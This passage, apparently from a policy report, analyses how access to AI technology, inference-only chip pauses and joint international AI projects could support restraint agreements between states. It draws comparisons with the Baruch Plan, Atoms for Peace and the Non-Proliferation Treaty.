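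### Conditions in the Emirates, suspicion in China

The United Arab Emirates is the closest real case of a government accepting conditions in exchange for advanced American AI technology. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. Under American pressure it moved to give up both, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under a security agreement backed by the US and UAE governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

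Access therefore persuaded G42, a company with plenty of money and another possible supplier, to make a real concession. But G42 gave up ties to China and did not give up developing frontier AI. The chips it can now buy can train models as well as run them, and Dennis and colleagues named the Emirates among the countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities. K2-Think, which G42 helped to develop, shows that Emirati developers also kept using Chinese models. The United States gained a more closely supervised customer, which is valuable for export controls but is little evidence of whether access could persuade a state to stop building its own models.

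The United States has offered China chips rather than models. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American export limits. The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the peak arithmetic speed of the H100, a leading chip when the limits were tightened in 2023, but it has more memory and faster access to it. Training depends mainly on arithmetic, while generating answers depends heavily on memory, so the H20 is much better at running models than at training them. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticises the export controls for focusing on training and overlooking how much China gains from such chips as running models becomes more important.

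The H20 can still train models, but less efficiently. A developer would need nearly 670,000 H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of 100,000 H100s. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that national security experts in Washington objected when the Trump administration decided in July 2025 to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, which the administration had stopped in April.

The Chinese government responded to the offer with suspicion. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained hidden controls, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has the full arithmetic speed of the H100, if the US government received a quarter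 of the proceeds. According to press reports in January 2026, Chinese authorities first held back imports and then approved some purchases.

Some of this resistance was probably bargaining, and some was support for Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies wanted the H20 and had bought $4.6 billion worth in the quarter before the April restrictions. Still, the regulator objected to the kind of feature that a restraint agreement might require. A chip that reports its location or accepts remote limits helps a supplier verify compliance and punish a breach, so a rival government may not want it in its data centres.

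### When a free model is nearly as good

The strength of a threat to withhold access depends partly on how far freely available models lag behind restricted ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones by about four months. The lag may be longer in areas that governments care about. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) cites an October estimate by Epoch AI of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

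Falling prices add to the redundancy that Dennis and colleagues warn about, and both reduce the penalty for cheating. In the earlier example, a payment of 20 that a party would lose if caught lowered the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 51 to 41 per cent. If the payment were access worth 20, but a free model provided three-quarters of the same value, a cheater would lose only 5 and the necessary chance would be 48 per cent.

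A pause further reduces the value of access unless it also covers open developers. If closed developers stop at an agreed ceiling and open ones continue at their recent pace, open models will reach the ceiling in about four months. After that, access to a restricted model is worth little more than downloading an open one. If everyone stops, open models remain a few months behind and access keeps its value. Access can therefore help hold an agreement together, but mainly once the agreement already includes open developers.

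Many of those developers are Chinese. China might be offered access to American models as a reward for restraint, and it could also undercut similar offers to other countries by releasing its own models for free.

A country can download a strong open model in an afternoon, but serving it to millions of people requires data centres with many scarce chips. A supplier may therefore have more influence over the computing power needed to run models than over the models themselves.

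### A hardwired pause

A proposal published in October 2026, which its 26 authors call a "hardwired pause", relies on this influence. Chipmakers would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. As the new chips became available, governments would retire the old ones. Three of the authors, the Berkeley professors Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, write in Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more.

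AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a simpler version of the idea, in which the government could require companies to use all their compute for inference. Inspectors would have to keep checking that the companies obeyed, whereas the hardwired pause would build the restriction into the chip. Krueger, another of the authors and the founder of a non-profit that warns about AI risks, says in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that the chips could not advance the frontier even if someone stole or smuggled them.

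Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, while inference does not change them. An inference chip can therefore omit some of the operations that training needs, or run only officially approved models. The strictest design fixes one approved model's weights in the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want one when a better model will appear within months. A pause would solve that problem by keeping the approved model current for years.

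Chips with fixed weights would be more secure than chips that only lack training operations. Developers now improve models partly by letting them attempt many problems and reinforcing whatever worked. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. Chips that only lack training operations could generate the attempts, and a smaller number of hidden training chips could then update the weights. Chips with fixed weights would be of little use for this because they could not run the updated model.

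The case for the pause rests on the scale of frontier training and the small number of companies that make the equipment for it. Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines for printing chips and depends on mirrors from one German company. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

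Krueger says that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. An escaped 0.1 per cent would amount to 100,000 chips only if the world had 100 million. But better training methods would reduce the number a cheater needs. If efficiency doubled every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 after three years and about 100 after ten. At 20 per cent a year, it would still take about 16,000 after ten years. A pause could last a decade only if efficiency improved slowly, and its proposed length depends on this.

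Governments would therefore probably have to restrict research as well as chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar regime that would restrict research on more capable general-purpose AI and on training spread across many sites. Secret chip factories are another danger. *How to Catch a GPU* considers them infeasible for frontier chips today but expects them to become feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

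The hardwired pause proposal acknowledges other difficulties. Fithian says that tools for verifying what existing chips are doing are still in development. Politicians in the United States and China might lose patience, and the companies with approved models could become protected monopolies. The ten-year version also assumes that both countries want to pause, so long as each can verify that the other has stopped, so it would help them carry out an agreement but wouldn't give them a reason to sign one.

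It could, however, make access more attractive as part of the agreement. A recipient with inference-only chips in its own data centre would not have to send its queries to a foreign company, and if the chips had no remote controls, the supplier could not switch them off but only refuse to replace them. If chips lasted five years and a country normally replaced a fifth of them each year, it would lose 20 per cent of its capacity after one year of an embargo and 40 per cent after two. The country would have time to negotiate or prepare, but a government tempted to cheat would still face a growing loss.

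The two powers would have to agree on how many chips each received and which models ran on them. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. A pause that preserved this difference would leave the United States with far more capacity to use the approved models. Dennis and colleagues note that more computing during inference can by itself improve a model's performance on mathematics and reasoning. China might reasonably ask for a larger share of the new chips, or for chips containing the best American model. It could not easily buy either elsewhere, although chips with an American model inside could revive its fear of hidden controls.

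### Access in return for safety commitments

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and access to them, "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It is mainly for countries that current AI development risks leaving out, and it includes what those countries would need to have in place first.

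Preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities may be the most useful thing a country without a frontier programme can offer. It could secure the servers it uses, report smuggled chips and refuse to host forbidden training. A rival with a frontier programme could protect a shared model from thieves and terrorists while training a stronger one of its own, so its access would also have to depend on an explicit commitment not to train one.

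Access can also increase the dangers an agreement is meant to reduce. Dennis and colleagues warn that it could help more people misuse AI, and that sharing resources could bring more competitors to the frontier, each under pressure to cut safety testing. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers helps limit competition, but people could still misuse the model. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, *The Closing Window* would require either monitoring for forbidden uses or chips that run only safer, approved models. Even small groups of chips would need supervision if they could run the dangerous model.

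Dennis and colleagues list two further challenges, which concern the leader's willingness to share at all. Sharing may be intractable because it requires companies and governments to act against their own interests. It may also be most contentious when AI matters most strategically. A leader could remove the capabilities most relevant to national security before giving others access, but what remains may be worth much less to the recipients. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems, but it can also help an attacker break into them. Removing this ability makes the leader safer from attack, but it gives a rival worried about its own defences less reason to accept access instead of building its own model.

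## Would a joint international project remove the reason to race?

A joint international project would give its members little reason to race one another to a discovery. But they would still have rivals outside the project and could fight over who controlled it. Most of the proposed projects would also build the most advanced AI themselves, perhaps sooner than companies would.

The case for a joint project rests on shared ownership. In the earlier invented example, winning was worth 100, losing 0 and disaster −100. If the two sides merge their programmes and each own half, each gets 50 whichever side's researchers make the discovery, so the gap between winning and losing falls from 100 to zero. With no rival to beat, the project can take more care. If that cuts the chance of disaster from 30 to 10 per cent, the project is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 to each side. A pause was worth 10,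 and racing was worth 19 to the stronger side and −9 to the weaker.

A joint project also makes cheating less tempting. Secretly racing a rival that had paused was worth 52, or 42 more than keeping the pause. If a secret programme were also worth 52 to a project member, the member would gain only 17 by starting one. A 21 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter the member, compared with 51 per cent under a pause.

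But the two sides might also prefer the project to a pause. In this example, they do unless they put the project's chance of disaster above about 27 per cent. An offer of joint ownership could therefore replace a pause that both would otherwise have accepted.

A third developer might stay outside the project. In the simple contest described earlier, three equal rivals for a prize of 100 each spend about 22 on winning it. If two of them merge, the project and the outsider each spend 25. Total spending falls from about 67 to 50, but the outsider spends slightly more than before, and the contest ends only if it joins too.

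### Who would own the project

People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) attributes the appeal to cost. Particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so European states paid for them together, and the data centres that train frontier models are becoming too expensive for almost everyone. The comparison fails on security because particle physics at CERN has little military use, so rivals can share it, whereas a frontier model could be a strategic asset that each side would try to steal. Belfield concludes that a joint American and Chinese project is "neither feasible nor desirable".

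A laboratory could resemble CERN more closely by not building frontier models. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, propose an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers computing power and advanced models for safety research. They warn that it might struggle to get access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. Even if the project succeeded, it would not narrow the prize gap, because its members would own no part of what the companies built.

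Four other designs would offer a stake in frontier AI development itself. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single secure institution that alone could develop advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a company-like body owned mainly by the United States and its allies. Belfield suggests a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading Western companies. In Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, existing companies would continue developing AI while investors around the world bought their shares.

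| Design | Members | Ownership and votes | Access to results | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Open to all states | No shares or voting rules proposed | Signatories share vetted discoveries and economic gains | Chip export controls |
| "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | Nine founding states; other states and large companies can buy in | US 52%, other founders 15%, others up to 23%; 10% reserved for all countries in good standing | Profits in proportion to investment; right to buy frontier chips | Limited model access and a little equity if they stop frontier training; no AI trade if they don't |
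| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The US, its allies and Western companies | The US decides; allies and companies are consulted | Tiers, with the US first | China excluded, with possible agreements later |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders of existing companies | A share of company profits | Can become shareholders |

Only the first two would ban frontier training elsewhere, and they set very different limits. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run, a twentieth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. Developers have since trained many open models above that limit. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval only above 10²⁷ operations, 50 times the GPT-4 estimate. Both proposals allow the limit to change as methods improve.

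Forethought's voting rules give the United States control of ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what principles it should follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the eight allied founders could block them. However, the draft treaty attached to the note omits the requirement for founders' consent. Without that requirement, the allies could not block a decision on their own, because they would have only 15 per cent of the votes.

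These rules come from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states founded it in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 per cent from other members. For some of these decisions, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

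Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969. In exchange for early control, the United States had agreed to renegotiate the terms later, and from 1973 the new terms capped its vote at 40 per cent. Intelsat shows that a dominant state may accept partners in a strategically important technology even when it could proceed alone. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because the American government founded Intelsat to speed the technology up, seeking a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries.

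Open Global Investment would be the easiest of the four to begin, because the companies and their shares already exist. The proposal combines wide foreign shareholding with stronger corporate governance, protection against expropriation, government rules for responsible development and any feasible international agreements. The proposal describes this approach as more practical than a new institution if AGI arrives soon. Like the cross-shareholdings discussed earlier, foreign shareholdings would narrow the prize gap. But the companies would keep competing, and foreign governments would gain no say over how an American lead was used. Large foreign purchases would also need approval from the American government, which can refuse on security grounds.

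### The attempt to share the atom

Governments seriously discussed international ownership of a dangerous technology in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, asked a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal for a plan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer shaped the group's thinking. The Department of State published the plan as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

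*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a plan for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb, because the consultants who drafted the plan thought inspections alone would not be enough. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the consultants wrongly believed could be made useless for weapons. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have most of them if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, but would not stop atomic work before the authority existed.

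Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June, calling it "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He wanted swift punishment for violators, without the usual Security Council veto, and he returned much of the mining and refining to private industry. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and controls would come afterwards. The veto would stay.

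Any country that was behind might have shared some of the Soviet objections. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium supplies. Baruch's plan required it to disclose both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end and could abandon the process along the way. Inspectors might also have revealed where to bomb the Soviet programme. Since most members of the United Nations sided with the United States, a Soviet physicist advising the delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice.

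Better terms might still have failed. After August 1945 Stalin committed himself to building a bomb, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. American support was weak too. Many officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and wanted the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. On 31 December ten countries voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

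Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", with more than one sufficient cause. They think clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status, or two powers with equal conventional and nuclear forces, which could have traded like for like. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know less about the Soviet side. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. According to Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, Lilienthal himself later considered the plan's approach misguided.

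The Baruch Plan would have closed the prize gap once the United States had given up its last bomb, but it would have made the Soviet Union more vulnerable until then. An AI project that included China would have the same timing problem. China would have to reveal its data centres and close its own programme, the American companies would have to hand over their best models, and neither side would want to go first. The temptation to keep an advantage may be greater with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody has identified a level beyond which more capable AI stops being useful.

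### Leaving with the knowledge, or taking the building

A member could spend a few years in the project, learn how to build frontier models and then leave to race alone. The detection threshold of 21 per cent was based on the assumption that a cheater was sure to lose once caught. If what it had learned in the project gave it an even chance in the race that followed, getting caught would be worth 5 instead of −30, and deterring it would require a 36 per cent chance of detection.

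Britain did something similar after the Second World War, restarting its own atomic programme and testing a bomb in 1952. It had transferred its atomic expertise to the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first bombs, but Belfield notes that the Americans excluded it from decisions and afterwards denied it access to the bomb. Britain had learned from the joint project but had no stake in it that would have made a separate programme unnecessary.

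Intelsat gave members free access to its inventions and technical data. By the 1980s it was competing with regional systems such as Europe's Eutelsat, although it isn't clear how much the shared information helped them. The damage to Intelsat was mainly commercial, but in AI a breakaway member could restart the race. To prevent this, Hausenloy and colleagues would divide MAGIC's researchers into separate groups, forbid them to work on similar projects after leaving, and vet findings before sharing them, even with signatory countries. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubts that any multilateral project could stop its technology from spreading. If secrecy did work, members would depend on the project as completely as a state that rents a foreign model depends on its supplier.

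The host country could act more quickly by seizing the building. In the example, an American government with 52 per cent of the project could take the rest once the AI worked. Forethought's 2026 note proposes putting half of the data centres outside the United States, giving the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches and dividing the encrypted model weights among the founders. Such measures could deny the host a finished model, but its engineers would still know how to train another. Forethought's earlier report on Intelsat leaves open whether anything could restrain a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

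The allies in Belfield's proposal would have less protection, since the data centres would be in the United States under American guard. The allies could withdraw if they disliked how the project was going. That threat would be strong while the project needed their chips and money, but much weaker once the data centres were running.

Members may also fight over control before anything is built. Suppose one member owns 52 per cent of the project and the other 48, and that winning is worth 100 points, half from money and half from the power to decide how to use the AI. If the majority owner makes all the decisions, it gets 26 + 50 = 76 points and its partner gets 24. The majority owner gets 52 points more, although its stake is only 4 percentage points larger. Neither member needs to race for the discovery any more, but each has a strong reason to demand the majority or refuse to join. Giving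 the minority owner a veto over major decisions would share some of the power, but it could paralyse the project in an emergency.

Companies would compete in a similar way. Forethought's proposed project would hire one or more of them to develop its AI, so before the hiring, each would have a reason to show that it had the best model. Belfield's proposed partnership would start with a pilot alongside the existing companies and absorb their frontier projects only in its fourth phase, so at first it would add another competitor.

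### Faster or slower?

Forethought's project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. Belfield expects that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. At that pace, a run three times as large would happen about ten months sooner than it otherwise would, and one ten times as large would happen 21 months sooner.

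The note accepts that this would accelerate AI, but argues that earlier AGI is worth accepting if its developers have enough of a lead to stop when they need to. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this argument, since doubling a small lead doubles the leader's level of safety. But a lead makes a pause possible without ensuring that it happens. The note says that being able to stop for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, which may be right if those months come when the danger is greatest. Those pauses would still not make up for the 10 to 21 months by which the project had advanced the frontier.

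MAGIC is much closer to a restraint agreement. It would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would then expand their abilities slowly, and stop if it could not show that they were safe. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, perhaps for finding new medicines, whose results cost almost nothing to share with another country. Those results would in effect be the reward for accepting the moratorium. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence yet for the safer kinds of AI they want to build, and they do not address whether states would agree to the moratorium. A government that accepted it would already have agreed to the hardest part of a restraint agreement, so the project would mainly give it a reason to stay.

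### The states left out

China is the most important potential outsider. Under Forethought's plan, China could buy shares but would not be a founder, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make Chinese membership easier. If China did no more than agree to stop frontier training, it would receive part of the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing. Half of that is divided equally among countries and half by population. With about 17 per cent of the world's people, China would get just under 1 per cent of the project if every country qualified.

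That offer may be more persuasive than it sounds. In the invented example, the weaker side expected −9 from racing, mainly because a race was dangerous. If it stayed out of a careful project and received 1 per cent of the prize, it would expect about −9.1, so a slightly larger share would win it over. But if it put its chance of winning a race at 40 per cent instead of 30, it would want about 9 per cent of the project. If it thought it could get a mutual pause instead, it would want 22 per cent. These calculations include only money and safety. Forethought would also promise outsiders not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a government that didn't believe this promise would want more than a dividend.

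Belfield would exclude China at first and seek agreements with it in the last phase. He argues that an allied project would alarm China less than a purely American one, because it would be hard to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack in secret. The partners could also share some test results with China. Yet he counts a clear lead over China among the project's main advantages, and says a rival that could not win would have to give in, negotiate or threaten force. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb by building its own, and to Intelsat with Intersputnik, a satellite network that stayed small. China seems better placed to build a serious rival than the Soviet Union was in satellites, since it is only months behind the American frontier by the estimate given earlier.

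Exclusion could also push American allies to start their own project. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers and cheap Scandinavian or French electricity. Belfield calls this very much a second-best choice, and doubts that East Asian governments would risk losing American military protection. Still, the possibility gives the allies some leverage to demand a place in the American project.

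### What governments have paid for

Some governments already own AI infrastructure together. Through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the European Union and participating countries share the cost of supercomputers for researchers and companies. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for several very large data centres, and likened the arrangement to a CERN for AI. Governments have also cooperated on testing. Belfield describes an international network of AI safety institutes whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU's AI Office.

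None of these three initiatives requires its members to stop training models beyond a certain level. The safety institutes can test a model but do not own a share of it, so they leave the prize gap unchanged. The European data centres are meant to help European developers train very large models. If the centres succeed, they will add competitors at the frontier.

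## What did Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieve?

Atoms for Peace spread civilian nuclear technology around the world, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later made that technology part of a deal in which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although at least 40 could probably build them. The offer of technology helped get the treaty adopted and gave its members something to lose, but alliances and the threat of sanctions probably did at least as much to keep members compliant. Some of the technology also made weapons easier to build.

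### From a speech to a treaty

In December 1953, seven years after the Baruch Plan failed, President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal to the United Nations. The nuclear powers would give an international agency some of their uranium and other fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The agency would supply the material to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming.

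The United States began signing agreements with individual countries before the agency was set up, starting with Turkey in 1955. It offered research reactors, fuel and training in return for a promise to use them peacefully. Other suppliers did the same. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) counts more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of states from 1950 to 2000.

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012) describes its purpose as improving security by reducing the incentives to seek nuclear weapons. It never became the fuel bank Eisenhower had in mind, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. Its more important work was safeguards, the inspections and accounts that show whether a country has diverted civilian material to other uses. *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies*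 argues that international nuclear trade could not work without safeguards, and that the only alternative is the kind of international ownership Baruch proposed.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, but cannot punish violators itself. Thirteen of the 35 seats on the Agency's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22. This gives recipients a say in the Agency's decisions while guaranteeing the main suppliers a seat.

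The Non-Proliferation Treaty began as an American and Soviet project to stop other states from getting the bomb. By the end of 1966 the two had agreed that it should ban the transfer of weapons technology to any state without it. Stafford and Trager's case study of the negotiations describes how other governments objected to a permanent division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within ten years. These countries, whose signatures the superpowers most wanted, insisted on guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968.

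Article III of the treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept the Agency's safeguards, which must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV gives every member a right to peaceful nuclear technology and obliges members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. In the meantime, the treaty lets only five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967.

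Stafford and Trager see their Goldilocks effect in this history, because the objectors were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but far enough from one to value help with nuclear energy. That is plausible, but they chose the case to illustrate their model, so it does little to test it. India, Pakistan and Israel all had dangerous neighbours, never signed the treaty, and built weapons.

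### The Indian test

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier insisted on inspections. Like any reactor that runs on uranium, this one produced plutonium. India built a plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with that plutonium.

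The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, and so claimed to have kept its promise. India had not signed the treaty, so the test did not violate it. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but could not take back the plutonium or what Indian scientists had learned.

The test led suppliers to tighten their conditions. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, the test prompted the United States to help set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, in which exporting countries agree on common rules. Congress also grew uneasy when the American government sought nuclear agreements with Egypt and Israel only months after the test, and in 1978 it passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act.

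The most important change came in 1978, when the United States began exporting nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). Without this rule, a country could open an imported reactor to inspectors and make plutonium in another that they could not inspect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule only in 1992, almost 40 years after Eisenhower's speech.

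The United States also tried to stop its allies from selling the most dangerous equipment. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan sought plants to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing). Each said it needed them for nuclear energy. Miller reports that in every case American pressure prevented at least some of the exports or led to stricter safeguards.

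Suppliers have not applied their conditions consistently. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 rule at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. India gained access to foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. A treaty member that had given up weapons to get the same access could reasonably question why it had needed to.

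### Was the treaty a bargain?

Scholars disagree about whether the treaty traded technology for restraint. Swango (2014), whose argument Stafford and Trager discuss, thinks it did not. In 1968 the United States had not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and it was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty.

Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian help was essential to persuading the other states to accept the treaty. Swango himself notes that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not join such an unequal system unless they got something in return. Gibbons (2020) finds that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. By then, the Indian test had led most major suppliers to help only states that had joined a non-proliferation agreement.

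The two views are easier to reconcile if the treaty became more of a bargain over time. In 1968 the benefit clauses helped to win votes, but they gave states little reason to comply because a state could get much the same help without joining. Once suppliers began to demand membership and full safeguards, a state had to give something up to get the technology and could lose it by cheating. These export rules turned the general promise in Article IV into an incentive, although the article's wording stayed the same.

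### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Fuhrmann argues that the sharing backfired. In his data on cooperation agreements, countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". Stafford and Trager point out that the same study found that states that had joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

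Other researchers have studied narrower kinds of help. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, examines what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning bomb designs and technology for enrichment or reprocessing. He finds that these transfers are an important cause of proliferation because they let a state skip stages of design and learn from more experienced scientists. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examine the Agency's own technical aid, which earlier studies had overlooked. They find that states receiving aid for the nuclear fuel cycle (producing and handling reactor fuel) are more likely to seek weapons.

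Fuhrmann's article was controversial. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Fuhrmann in the same journal. Hymans (2011), who studied Tito's Yugoslavia, argues that civilian cooperation may often make it harder for a developing country to build weapons.

All of these studies have to deal with selection. A government that wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian nuclear help, so help and weapons programmes may be correlated even if the help has no effect. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries are interested in nuclear weapons, and half of those 20 start a programme whether or not they receive help, while none of the other 80 do. If 16 of the 20 seek and receive help, and 24 of the other 80 also receive it, then 8 of the 40 recipients start a programme, or 20 per cent. Among the 60 countries without help, only 2 do, or about 3 per cent. Help would appear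 to make a programme six times as likely even though it had no effect.

The same problem can make the treaty look more effective than it is. Suppose only 4 of the 20 interested countries join, along with 76 of the others. Then 2 of the 80 members start a programme, compared with 8 of the 20 non-members, even if the treaty changed no country's decision.

In another study based on the same agreements, Fuhrmann finds that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also favour other democracies. An ally that is already protected may have less need of a bomb, which would hide some of the harm done by nuclear assistance. The suppliers' preferences also suggest that they often used nuclear technology to strengthen friendships, whether or not the recipient was likely to build weapons.

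Miller asks more specifically whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek weapons. His data cover every country in every year from 1954 to 2000, except years when the country already had a weapons programme under way.

| Country's situation in a given year | Number of observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
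| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

Countries with a working power reactor were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme than countries without one, but when reactors under construction are also counted, they were more than twice as likely. Both comparisons are based on only about 15 decisions to seek weapons in almost half a century. Only Argentina's came after a power reactor was running, and scholars doubt that Argentina ever meant to build a bomb.

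Miller then accounts for other differences between countries, such as wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries. Energy programmes go with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of his nine models, but the effect is not clearly different from zero in any of them. Of the models that account for wealth and industry, the one least favourable to his argument shows an energy programme raising the odds by 40 per cent. If the chance of starting a weapons programme is 0.2 per cent a year, that would raise the chance over 30 years from about 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Basic industrial capacity multiplies the odds by seven.

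Miller also finds no clear evidence that having an energy programme helped countries finish a bomb. Four of the nine countries that sought weapons while they had an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight that sought them without one. With so few cases, he cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but a large one looks unlikely.

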